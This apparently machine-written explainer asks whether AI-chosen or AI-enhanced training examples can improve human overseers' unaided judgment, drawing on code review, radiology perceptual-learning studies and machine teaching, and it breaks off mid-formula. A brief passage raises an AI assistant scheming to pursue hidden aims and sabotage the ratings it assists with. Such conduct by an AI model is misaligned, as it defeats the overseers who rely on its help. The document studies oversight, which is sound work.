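# Can AI-generated training examples make human overseers better judges on their own?

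## What unaided judgment is and why overseers need it

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Often an AI system has written the change, and a second AI system summarises it for the reviewer and marks lines that look wrong. Suppose a reviewer works this way for a year and then loses the assistant, because the service is down or because her company has begun to doubt the assistant itself. Working alone, she may catch more faults than she did before she ever had the assistant, because she learned from a year of accurate comments where faults tend to occur, or she may catch fewer, because she had relied on the assistant to find them.

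An overseer's unaided accuracy is how often she judges correctly without AI help, and her aided accuracy is how often she does so with it. AI might raise unaided accuracy by supplying material to learn from. A program can select instructive examples, alter them to make a telling feature stand out, generate new ones or label them, and people can study the result and then work alone. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from medical images and board games, since few experiments have trained people to check the answers of AI systems.

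### What overseers do

The reviewer is an overseer, a person whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. The least demanding kind of success is handover, in which a person takes over once the system fails. In error detection, the person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding kind is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

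The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what this involves: watching for anomalies, resisting the tendency to accept whatever the system suggests, interpreting its output, and overriding it when necessary. The paper adds that such rules rarely address whether a person can do all this at each decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes.

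Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge without help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe two earlier uses of the term in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making a limited amount of human attention go far in training a model, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), uses "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also mean covering a great many outputs. Software has both problems, volume and difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm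 reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand.

The usual remedies give overseers more help from AI. One model criticises another's answer, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a protocol splits a hard task into pieces that people can check. Jain and colleagues use the term "rater assistance" for an AI system that points out flaws or does part of the checking, as the code reviewer's assistant does.

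### The tool effect and the trainer effect

AI help can make a reviewer more accurate while it is present, which is called the tool effect. It can also improve the reviewer's unaided accuracy after the help is gone, which is called the trainer effect. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines both effects in a field experiment in which medical students diagnosing lung cancer had AI in their training, in their practice, or in both.

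Neither implies the other. The scores below are invented. Each is the number of correct verdicts on a new set of 100 code changes.

| How the assistant and the reviewer work | Alone, before | With the assistant, first week | Alone, afterwards | Tool effect | Trainer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments appear during the review; the reviewer still reads every line | 70 | 85 | 70 | +15 | 0 |
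| Comments appear only after the reviewer has given a verdict | 70 | 70 | 79 | 0 | +9 |
| Comments appear during the review; the reviewer reads only the marked lines | 70 | 85 | 62 | +15 | −8 |

Reviewers learn from comments they see after giving a verdict, though these comments can't raise their current score. Comments shown during the review raise the score immediately, even if the reviewer learns nothing. A reviewer who stops reading the lines without comments gets the same improvement but loses skill, which is called deskilling. Researchers have measured a similar loss among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

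A company that records only aided scores would see no difference between the first reviewer and the third. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, finds the same gap in usage records from AI services, which cover millions of conversations and show what people produce with the tool but not what they could do without it. Developers used to learn partly through code review itself. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Half of those who answered the question agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. The survey recorded developers' perceptions and did not test their skill.

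### Why unaided skill matters when help is always there

The trainer effect would still matter if the assistant were always available, partly because somebody has to judge the assistant. When it marks a line as faulty, the reviewer must decide whether the mark is right, and when it marks nothing, she must decide whether it has missed a fault. A second assistant could check the first, but then someone has to judge the second. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Even the accuracy figures that persuade people to trust an assistant usually come from comparing its answers with human labels. Jain and colleagues, for example, scored their fact-checking model against the verdicts of high-quality human raters.

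The assistant's errors may also match those of the system under review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. A model acting as judge then marks the shared mistake as correct. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in three leading models, a GPT, a Claude and a Grok. As judges, each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The paper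 estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation, which gives about 1.4 for these three.

People make different mistakes from models, though the overlap is larger than one might hope. On safety-related questions, Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. On 12.7% of all items in the study, Sonnet was wrong and the majority of three unaided people was right. These are the items where a human check is worthwhile, but only if the person can still reach the right answer when the model does not.

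An overseer's AI assistant may also be untrustworthy. Jain and colleagues note that a capable enough model might scheme, meaning that it pursues its own aims while concealing them, and so sabotage the ratings it assists with. An overseer who suspects this cannot settle the matter by asking the assistant. The same problem arises if the assistant has been tampered with or has an unnoticed bug.

### The case for counting only the joint score

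Many people in the field would say that unaided judgment is the wrong thing to measure. They would argue that the final verdict protects the public, so if a person and an AI system are right more often together, the person's ability alone hardly matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, accordingly sets the goal that the team outperform either member. Jain and colleagues achieved this on one fact-checking task. Their model alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. When people with access to its evidence took over the sentences where its confidence was low, the combined accuracy was 91.3%.

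A stronger version of this view is that training people may be a waste of time, since scalable oversight exists because unaided judgment is not always enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists the selection and training of judges among the ways to improve oversight, but predicts that such measures will fall short because human judgment has fixed limits. Some companies have already stopped using human reviewers. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software firm StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires human review.

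The joint score is the right thing to measure when the assistant is trustworthy and always present. It is not independent of unaided skill, however. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge separately and a second person decides whenever they disagree. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and all errors are independent, the final verdict is right with probability

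*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the first person is, and where only the AI is; in the last two the second person must also be right. Take an AI system that is right 80% of the time. With people who are right 60% of the time alone, the arrangement scores about 74%, worse than the AI by itself. At 70% it scores about 83%, and at 80% about 90%. The people's unaided accuracy decides whether including them helps at all. (Correlated errors would change these figures.)

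An average can also hide losses on particular cases. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on rater assistance, Bridgers (2024) describes a pattern in which help raises overall accuracy, but people do worse than they would have done alone on the cases that the assistant gets wrong. Shi and colleagues report that when raters saw three candidate answers from a model, the accuracy of their majority verdicts barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the fall.

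Unaided skill still matters because the joint score depends partly on it. But the opposing view is right about what oversight is for, and right that training will not enable people to surpass every future system.

### Flagging more and discriminating better

The percentage of correct verdicts combines sensitivity and specificity, both of which training can change. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of bad cases that an overseer correctly flags. Specificity is the share of good cases that she correctly passes, and one minus specificity is the false-alarm rate. Anyone can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everything. An overseer needs discrimination, the ability to tell bad cases from good ones, and signal detection theory provides a way to measure it separately from readiness to flag. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the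 theory to the oversight of AI.

In the simplest version, described in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), every case leaves the judge with an impression of some strength. For a code reviewer that is how wrong a change looks. Impressions from good changes and from faulty ones form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer flags whatever lies above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

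d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart. Her response bias is where she sets the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compute it as c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a lower c means she needs less evidence to flag something.

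Suppose a training course raises a reviewer's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.90, but her false-alarm rate also rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Her d′ increases only from about 1.37 (0.84 + 0.52) to about 1.41 (1.28 + 0.13), while her bias moves much further, from −0.16 to −0.58. She flags more changes but is hardly better at telling faulty ones from good ones. Among 1,000 changes of which 100 are faulty, she would catch ten more faults but send back 135 more good changes, and her correct verdicts would drop from 710 to 585. That trade might be worthwhile where a missed fault is a disaster, but telling her to be stricter could have had the same effect without a course. If her false-alarm rate had stayed at 0.30, her d′ would have reached 1.81, and she would have learned to tell faulty changes from good ones more accurately.

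AI help can shift people's decision threshold without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without suggestions from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The suggestions led people to accept a theme on weaker evidence, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no steadier.

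### Four tests for a trainer effect

Fan defines unassisted capability as what a person can do without the tool, including retention over time and transfer to new problems. Evidence for a trainer effect must therefore come from testing people without the tool, after a delay, and on new problems. If they trained on AI-generated examples, the test must also use real cases.

The first requirement is that the cases be new, because a learner who sees the training examples again may remember the answers. The reviewer has to find faults in changes she has never seen.

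The test cases must also be real, because a generative model can leave traces in the pictures or texts it makes, and a learner may pick up those traces instead of the feature that matters. For overseers of AI, a real case is output that a system produced during ordinary work. Testing on real cases is harder than planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a way to check whether overseers are still paying attention, because someone must first establish the right verdict.

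A test of unaided judgment must exclude help, including an AI assistant open in another window. Bodkin and colleagues propose such a condition for staff at AI companies, who would have to explain their work to an auditor without AI assistance.

Finally, some time must pass between training and the test. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person can do during practice, from learning, which lasts through a delay and a change of conditions. Fan points out that either can improve without the other. A test at the end of the training session may therefore measure only performance.

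Passing all four would show that people can do the task, but not that the AI taught them. In Benk and Miller's experiment, d′ rose between the ten practice trials and the ten test trials in every group, including the one without AI. Practice alone improves performance a good deal, so evidence that an AI trainer helps requires the people it trained to do better than people who practised for as long on ordinary examples.

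## How people learn to recognise categories from labelled examples

People can learn a good deal from an hour with ordinary labelled pictures, which makes such practice a strong baseline for any AI trainer. At the University of Melbourne, students with no medical training looked at X-rays of hips, one at a time, and pressed a key to say whether the bone was broken. After a mistake, they saw the same X-ray again with arrows pointing to any fracture. Nobody taught them anatomy or gave them rules to follow. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* that the best of these students would match hospital radiologists on new X-rays after 52 minutes.

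Psychologists call the exercise perceptual training and the resulting improvement perceptual learning. The learner sees a case, gives an answer, and finds out at once whether it was right, then repeats this, often for several hundred cases. The cases have to vary. Chen and colleagues let the angle and scale of the bone vary between pictures, so a student could not succeed by remembering what one broken hip looked like. Usually the cases are real, and a person or a simple rule selects them.

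### What changes in the learner

Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, divide the effects of perceptual learning into discovery and fluency. Discovery means finding out which features and relations determine the category. Experts pick these out and take them in as larger units, ignoring the irrelevant details that novices also attend to. Fluency means picking up the same information faster and with less effort. People can be accurate without being fluent. The paper describes pupils midway through a first algebra course who solved equations such as *x* + 4 = 12 correctly about 80% of the time but took 28 seconds over each one.

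Fluency can help people discover new patterns. In 1899 the psychologists Bryan and Harter reported that telegraph operators learning to receive Morse code would stop improving, keep practising, and then improve again. They suggested that once the operators could take in the code with little effort, they had attention to spare for larger patterns.

Chen and colleagues think of discovery as a change of weights. Early stages of the visual system already respond to simple properties of a picture, and later stages add up these responses, counting some for more than others:

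evidence of a fracture = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is the strength of one feature in the picture, and each *w* is how much the viewer relies on it. Feedback raises the weights of features that go with fractures and lowers the weights of those that don't. Better weights raise d′. Chen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they analysed d′ instead of the percentage correct, so the students did learn to discriminate.

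*Perceptual Learning* (Goldstone, 1998) lists this weighting of attention as one of four mechanisms. Through the other three, people develop detectors for particular things they have often seen (imprinting), learn to tell apart things that used to look alike (differentiation), and fuse several parts into a single unit (unitization).

People find it hard to explain judgements that combine many weak cues. For example, Chen and colleagues observe that most people can tell a man's face from a woman's by combining the distances between features, the contrast around the eyes and lips, the hair and other cues. None of these is reliable alone, and hardly anyone could explain how they combine them.

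Novices can learn to detect abnormalities at a glance after brief training. Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell whether it is abnormal more often than chance would allow, an ability researchers had attributed to long experience. DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, tested 20 undergraduates for the same ability. The students first learned to sort microscope pictures of skin into normal tissue and four kinds of disease, which took them 45 minutes on average. They then saw pictures for half a second each, followed by a scrambled image that stopped further visual processing. Their d′ for telling abnormal from normal was 1.06, and they did about as well on new pictures (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10).

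After each verdict, the students said whether they had known or guessed. They called 45% of their verdicts guesses, and their d′ on these was still 0.68, compared with 1.44 when they said they knew. People can therefore learn something useful without being able to explain it or even noticing that they know it. However, the experiment compared the trained students only with chance, and untrained students might also have spotted some diseased tissue.

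DiGirolamo and colleagues also found that students who needed fewer normal pictures to learn the normal category were better at detecting abnormality when they said they knew the answer. The number of abnormal pictures they had needed made no difference. The researchers conclude that people detect faults by comparing a case with a mental template of what is normal. However, the study had 20 students, and the quick learners may just have been better at the task. If the template explanation is right, a training set for overseers needs many examples of acceptable output as well as examples of failures.

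It is uncertain how much the first glimpse of an image helps in real diagnosis. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which radiologists searched chest X-rays through a small moving window. The radiologists found lung nodules equally well whether or not they had first seen the whole X-ray.

### How far a few hours of practice go

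The hip study included 142 novices across six experiments. Each group saw between 200 and 1,280 training pictures, half of them showing a fracture that surgeons later confirmed, and then took a test on new X-rays without feedback. Before training, the first two groups were right 55.9% of the time, a little better than guessing. Accuracy generally rose with practice. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), a later study by several of the same researchers, gives the average as about 90% after two days of training, compared with 94% for the experts.

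Those two days did not bring the average student up to the level of the residents, doctors in their first or second year of training in radiology. The claim about matching radiologists applies only to the five best students in each group. Chen and colleagues picked these students by their scores on the first half of the final test and then used only their scores on the second half, so that lucky guesses would not inflate the result. They interpolated between groups to estimate that such students would need 1,037 pictures to reach the residents' level and 1,121 to reach the radiologists' level. The comparison is fairer than it sounds, because hospitals also select radiologists on merit, but it included only five radiologists and five residents. The students judged new, real cases without help, but they took the test straight after training, so the study did not test whether their skill lasted.

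Studies in dermatology have found similar results. Chen and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which undergraduates judged 100 pictures, one at a time, as melanoma or not and learned immediately whether they were right. On new pictures, their false-alarm rate was 19% lower than before training. DiGirolamo and colleagues note that the students' d′ also rose, which suggests that they had not just become reluctant to report melanoma. *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* describes a version for medical students with 47 diagnoses, in which students saw four pictures per question and picked the one that showed, for example, rosacea. The teachers ran it alongside the ordinary dermatology course and had no control group, so we can't tell how much students learned from the exercise and how much from the course.

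Chest tumours are much harder to see than broken hips. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained 60 novices whose d′ at the start was indistinguishable from zero. On each of four consecutive days, the novices saw 180 pairs of X-rays. For each pair, they clicked on the X-ray they thought contained a tumour, learned which one did, clicked where they thought the tumour was, and then saw its true position. In the tests, they saw one X-ray at a time, without feedback, and said whether the patient had cancer.

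Some of the novices trained on 30 tumour images and 30 normal ones, seeing each image 24 times. The others trained on twice as many images and saw each one 12 times. The table gives their average d′ at the final test, with each experiment weighted by its size.

| Training set | Participants | Images from training | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tumour and 30 normal images, 24 times each | 36 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
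| 60 tumour and 60 normal images, 12 times each | 24 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Both groups learned something that applied to new patients, and they did so about equally well. A d′ of 0.8 is modest, corresponding to about 66% correct for someone with no bias toward either answer. The group with fewer images also learned those particular images, which didn't help it judge new patients. Anyone who had tested that group only on its training images would have greatly overestimated how well it could judge new ones.

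Four days of training taught the novices nothing usable about the subtlest tumours. On new images, they reported cancer in 41% of cases with these tumours, the same rate as in healthy patients. They reported it in 66% of cases with the most obvious tumours.

### Choosing the next case by a rule

In a fixed or random sequence, the learner spends as much time on what she already knows as on what she keeps getting wrong. Kellman and Krasne (2018), in *Accelerating expertise*, describe a teaching program called a perceptual and adaptive learning module, which adjusts the sequence after every answer. The electrocardiogram version covers 15 diagnoses, each typically with 30 to 40 tracings of the heart's electrical activity, all from different patients. The learner has 30 seconds to choose among four diagnoses. She then sees the right answer, a description of its key features, and marks showing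 where they appear on the tracing.

The program keeps a priority score for every diagnosis and uses it to decide which to show next. The score depends on whether the student's last answer for that diagnosis was right, how long she took, and how many trials have passed since. After a wrong answer, the diagnosis returns soon, but only after at least three other trials. After a correct answer it returns later, with a delay that shrinks as the logarithm of the response time grows. Suppose a student gets one diagnosis wrong, a second right after 14 seconds, and a third right after three seconds. The first will return soonest and the third last. A returning diagnosis normally comes with a different patient's tracing, so the student can't answer by remembering the picture. Kellman and Krasne argue that it is best to repeat something when the learner can still get it right with some effort, and that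 no fixed schedule can time this correctly for every learner and every category.

Once the student has named a diagnosis correctly three times running, each time within 15 seconds, the program drops it and concentrates on the rest. This is called retirement, and the program treats it as a sign of mastery. DiGirolamo and colleagues used a module with a similar rule, and their results show how weak a sign it can be. Every student met the standard for all five categories, yet on 20 new pictures they averaged 42% correct, where guessing would give 20%. The arithmetic explains how this can happen. If a learner is right with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the average number of trials before three correct answers in a row is

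(1 − *p*³) / (*p*³(1 − *p*)).

Someone who stayed at 40% accuracy (*p* = 0.4) and answered quickly enough would "master" a category after about 24 attempts on average. Requiring a longer run of correct answers, or a separate test on new cases, would guard against this.

The modules have still done well in medical schools. In *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology*, Krasne, Hillman and colleagues (2013) gave an early module to first- and second-year medical students. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 13% after a median of 15 minutes' training. In 2015, Rimoin and colleagues used a module to teach medical students the shapes, arrangements and distribution of skin lesions. Waite and colleagues reviewed the modules for skin disease, tissue samples and heart ultrasound, and found larger gains in accuracy and speed than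 conventional teaching usually achieves. *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*, by Krasne, Stevens and colleagues, had the strongest design of the group, with 415 training tracings and 30 additional ones for each of three tests, given before training, immediately afterwards and after a delay.

The modules provide far more practice with feedback than a lecture does, so their better results may not be due to the adaptive rule. Isolating the rule's effect requires a comparison with the same practice in random order. Mettler and Kellman (2014) made this comparison in *Adaptive response-time-based category sequencing in perceptual learning*, and Kellman and Krasne report that the adaptive order worked better. Most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the method. A later group of researchers used a neural network to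 choose the sequence.

### What carries over to new cases

Laboratory work on perceptual learning long suggested that training would carry over very little to new cases. People who practise judging the tilt of a striped patch or the direction of moving dots get much better at it, but often only for the tilt or part of the visual field they practised with. Training on medical images has carried over better, perhaps because no two patients look the same and the learner has to find what their images have in common.

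Sha and colleagues tested what their novices had learned by showing them parts of the X-rays. When the tumour was cut out, the novices still scored above chance on images from training, evidently because they remembered incidental details of each image, such as a slightly darker rib cage. The background did not help them with new images. Seeing only a small square around the tumour helped a little. A square twice as wide, which included some of the surrounding tissue, was enough for them to judge both old and new images. The novices had apparently learned to use the contrast between a tumour and the tissue next to it, which is present in every patient.

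Varied examples should help people learn the general feature rather than incidental ones, but the evidence on how much variety they need is limited. Sha and colleagues interpret the hip study as showing that seeing more different pictures improves transfer, but the students who saw more pictures had also practised for longer. When Chen and colleagues held the amount of practice equal, participants learned as much from 320 pictures shown twice as from 640 shown once. The chest study also found no advantage on new images for the larger set. These studies had groups of two or three dozen people, too few to rule out a modest benefit, and even the smallest set contained 60 different X-rays. Still, the results suggest that a trainer with few good cases can reuse them, provided the final test uses others.

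People who trained only on hard cases did worse on a final test than people who trained on cases of all kinds, even though they had practised more. Chen and colleagues showed the first group 62 hip X-rays that earlier novices had often misjudged, four times each, and the second group 200 X-rays of all kinds, once each. They had expected the hard cases to help, because artificial neural networks generally learn faster from difficult examples. They attribute the result to the unrepresentative sample, since the test also included ordinary fractures. The smaller variety of X-rays may also have contributed. Either way, a course for overseers built entirely from the most deceptive failures could leave them worse at recognising the common ones.

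The training task also needs to resemble the final one. Marris and colleagues taught novices to grade fat in the liver from ultrasound images, on a scale from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe). One group of 90 graded a liver on each trial and then saw the correct grade. Another group of 71 saw two livers side by side, were told the two grades, and decided which liver had which. The pairs became more alike as the novices improved. The first group's average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade and the second group's by only about 0.3, although psychologists have good reasons to expect such comparisons to help, because they bring out small differences.

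The second group had learned to compare livers, but in the test they had to grade livers one at a time. They had also seen only two views of each liver instead of four, and a different mix of grades from the one in the test, so the experiment does not show that comparison is a bad way to train people in general. Sha and colleagues also trained novices on pairs, and those novices went on to judge single X-rays successfully. Their task was to decide whether there was a tumour, in both training and the test.

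Nearly all of these methods give immediate feedback. Marris and colleagues point out that in hospitals, feedback on a diagnosis often comes late or not at all. People can learn a little without feedback. Chen and colleagues shortened their final test from 180 pictures to 80 because the novices kept improving during it, even though they weren't told the answers. But Waite and colleagues warn that mere exposure is often not enough for substantial learning.

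Adding explanations to corrective feedback seems to help on some tasks but not others. Marris and colleagues cite work on mammograms and on scans of the appendix in which marking the relevant spot improved learning. In their own final experiment, 200 people graded livers after one of four kinds of training. One group saw arrows, circles and short descriptions of three features that radiologists had said they used, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels. Another learned the features one at a time, a third had both aids and a fourth had neither. All four groups improved by about the same amount. Grading a liver, unlike finding an appendix, does not depend on a single spot that an arrow can mark.

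Even successful training mainly improves people's performance on the kind of material they practised. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* reports an experiment in which people learned to recognise everyday objects hidden in visual noise, with a new picture on each of 800 trials. Their improvement was specific to the categories they had practised. In a mammogram study from 2000, summarised by Sha and colleagues, novices learned to find clusters of tiny calcium deposits but kept only part of their improvement when light and dark were reversed in the same images. According to Waite and colleagues, experienced radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in the children's picture books.

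### Trained novices and experts

An "expert" in these studies is usually a doctor with a certain rank or number of years in the job. Waite and colleagues think this is a poor measure of expertise. In one study of lung nodules, a first-year resident did better than a specialist in chest radiology, and several other studies found little relation between experience and accuracy. Radiologists still miss or misread about a third of abnormal images in tests, much as they did seventy years ago. Skill at reading images also grows fastest at the beginning of training. Dutch residents' scores on the image questions of a national test rose by about 17 percentage points in their first year and by about 2 in their last. This makes it less surprising that a gifted novice can catch up with a radiologist on one narrow task.

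On harder tasks the novices did not catch up with the experts. After four sessions of grading livers, the best-trained group in the ultrasound study was still off by about 1.2 grades on average, compared with 0.75 for the five experts. Most of the group's improvement had come in the first session. Marris and colleagues had no independent measure of the fat in each liver, so they scored everyone against the experts' own ratings, comparing each expert with the other four. This favours the experts somewhat, but the experts' figure came from all 505 livers, including the ambiguous ones that the novices never had to grade.

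When Marris and colleagues questioned the experts further, they found that grading a liver on ultrasound involved more than recognising a pattern. An expert might first notice from the look of the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's amplification too high, which changed what brightness meant in the rest of the picture and so which cues deserved attention. Deciding whether a hip is broken requires a good idea of what an unbroken one looks like, but no knowledge of how X-rays work. Code review probably involves both kinds of judgment, because some faults look wrong at a glance and others emerge only when the reviewer works out what the program will do. A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to teach people to spot the first kind of fault, but the experts' deductions about the ultrasound machine rested on medical and technical knowledge that the novices' training did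 not include.

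## Choosing and enhancing training images with a neural network

Adaptive teaching programs like those used in medical schools choose which diagnosis a student should see next, but not which picture of that diagnosis would teach her most. Machine teaching addresses this second choice by using algorithms to choose or build the examples from which a learner will learn best. This reverses the usual roles in machine learning, since the computer supplies the examples and a person learns from them.

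To choose well, an algorithm needs some model of how people respond to examples. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, proposed one for online workers who label pictures. In their model the learner always has one rule in mind, perhaps that butterflies are more colourful than moths. She keeps it while it gives right answers. After a wrong answer she jumps at random to another rule, and rules that would have failed on earlier pictures are less likely to come up. Each failure multiplies a rule's weight in this draw by

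1 / (1 + exp(2*m*)),

where *m* is how confidently the rule gave the wrong answer. A rule that was narrowly wrong (*m* = 0.1) keeps 45% of its weight, while one that was clearly wrong (*m* = 1) keeps 12%. The algorithm, STRICT, builds a course one picture at a time, always adding the picture that should most reduce the learner's errors. Early in the course this tends to be a clear case, because bad rules fail badly on clear cases. STRICT's courses therefore ran from easy to hard, although nobody had programmed them to.

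STRICT also needs a list of rules that people might hold. For butterflies and moths, Singla and colleagues asked 60 workers to label 160 pictures and inferred from their answers which rule each seemed to follow. They then used STRICT to teach other workers. On this task and two others, including spotting an endangered woodpecker, workers taught with STRICT labelled new pictures more accurately than untrained workers. Its advantage over randomly chosen teaching pictures was less certain, and for the woodpeckers it fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) later chose each picture based on the learner's answers so far.

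These courses told learners the right category but not what to look at. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) added a heat map to the feedback, marking the parts of the picture that a neural network had relied on. Its algorithm, EXPLAIN, also favours typical pictures and those with compact, easy-to-read heat maps. About 40 people in each group studied 20 pictures and then judged 20 new ones without feedback. The table gives the percentage they got right.

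| Material | Random pictures | Random pictures with heat maps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five species of butterfly | 65 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Retinal scans, three categories | 51 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Three handwritten Chinese characters | 47 | 59 | 52 | 46 |

EXPLAIN did well on the retinal scans, but on the Chinese characters it did no better than random pictures. The fourth character in its course belonged to the same category as the third but looked very different, and most people got it wrong. The algorithm had used a network's internal features to measure how similar pictures were. Mac Aodha and colleagues then had 51 online workers group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the similarity measure from those groupings, and rated the clarity of the heat maps by hand. With these changes, EXPLAIN's learners scored 65%. A teaching algorithm's similarity measure evidently has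 to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike, but asking dozens of people about every new kind of picture is laborious.

### Why the network needs adversarial training

A change too faint for people to notice can make an ordinary image-recognition network label a dog as a crab. To find such a change, a programmer calculates how each pixel affects the network's output and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. In adversarial training, the programmer keeps producing these altered pictures as the network learns, and trains it to label them correctly. The finished network no longer responds much to patterns people can't see. The changes that still affect its output are usually visible to people too.

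Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured the difference this makes to human viewers. They used both kinds of network to alter photographs of animals, and showed each result for a fifth of a second to online workers, who then picked one of nine animals. A pixel budget limited the size of each alteration, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers that make up the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of these numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 30 spread evenly would shift each one by about 0.08.

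At that budget, alterations designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the network had gone through adversarial training, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. The researchers could also choose which animal people would see instead, and viewers named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. People and networks still differed, since people typically needed about twice as large a change as a similar network did.

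### Scoring a picture and enhancing it

The same technique can push people towards the right answer. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), short for "Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement", used it to train novices. A logit is the raw score a network gives a picture for one category, before it converts the scores for all the categories into probabilities. The true-class logit is the score for the picture's correct category.

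People tend to find a picture easier when its true-class logit is higher. Talbot and colleagues showed 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. In 72% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer was for the picture with the higher logit, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Logits from an ordinary network predicted people's errors much less well, as did several earlier measures of difficulty, even in combination. The score also seems to reflect how clear a picture is to experts, since pictures of colon tissue had higher logits when more of the seven pathologists who labelled them had agreed. L-WISE turns logits into difficulty ratings by ranking the pictures in each category from the highest logit to the lowest, so a rating of 0.10 or less marks the easiest tenth.

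Enhancing a picture means changing its pixels to raise the true-class logit. The enhanced picture is

*x*′ = *x* + *δ*,

where *δ* is the change that makes the following quantity as large as possible while its size ‖*δ*‖ stays within *ε*:

*L*ₜ(*x* + *δ*) − [*α* / (|*C*| − 1)] × Σ *L*_c(*x* + *δ*).

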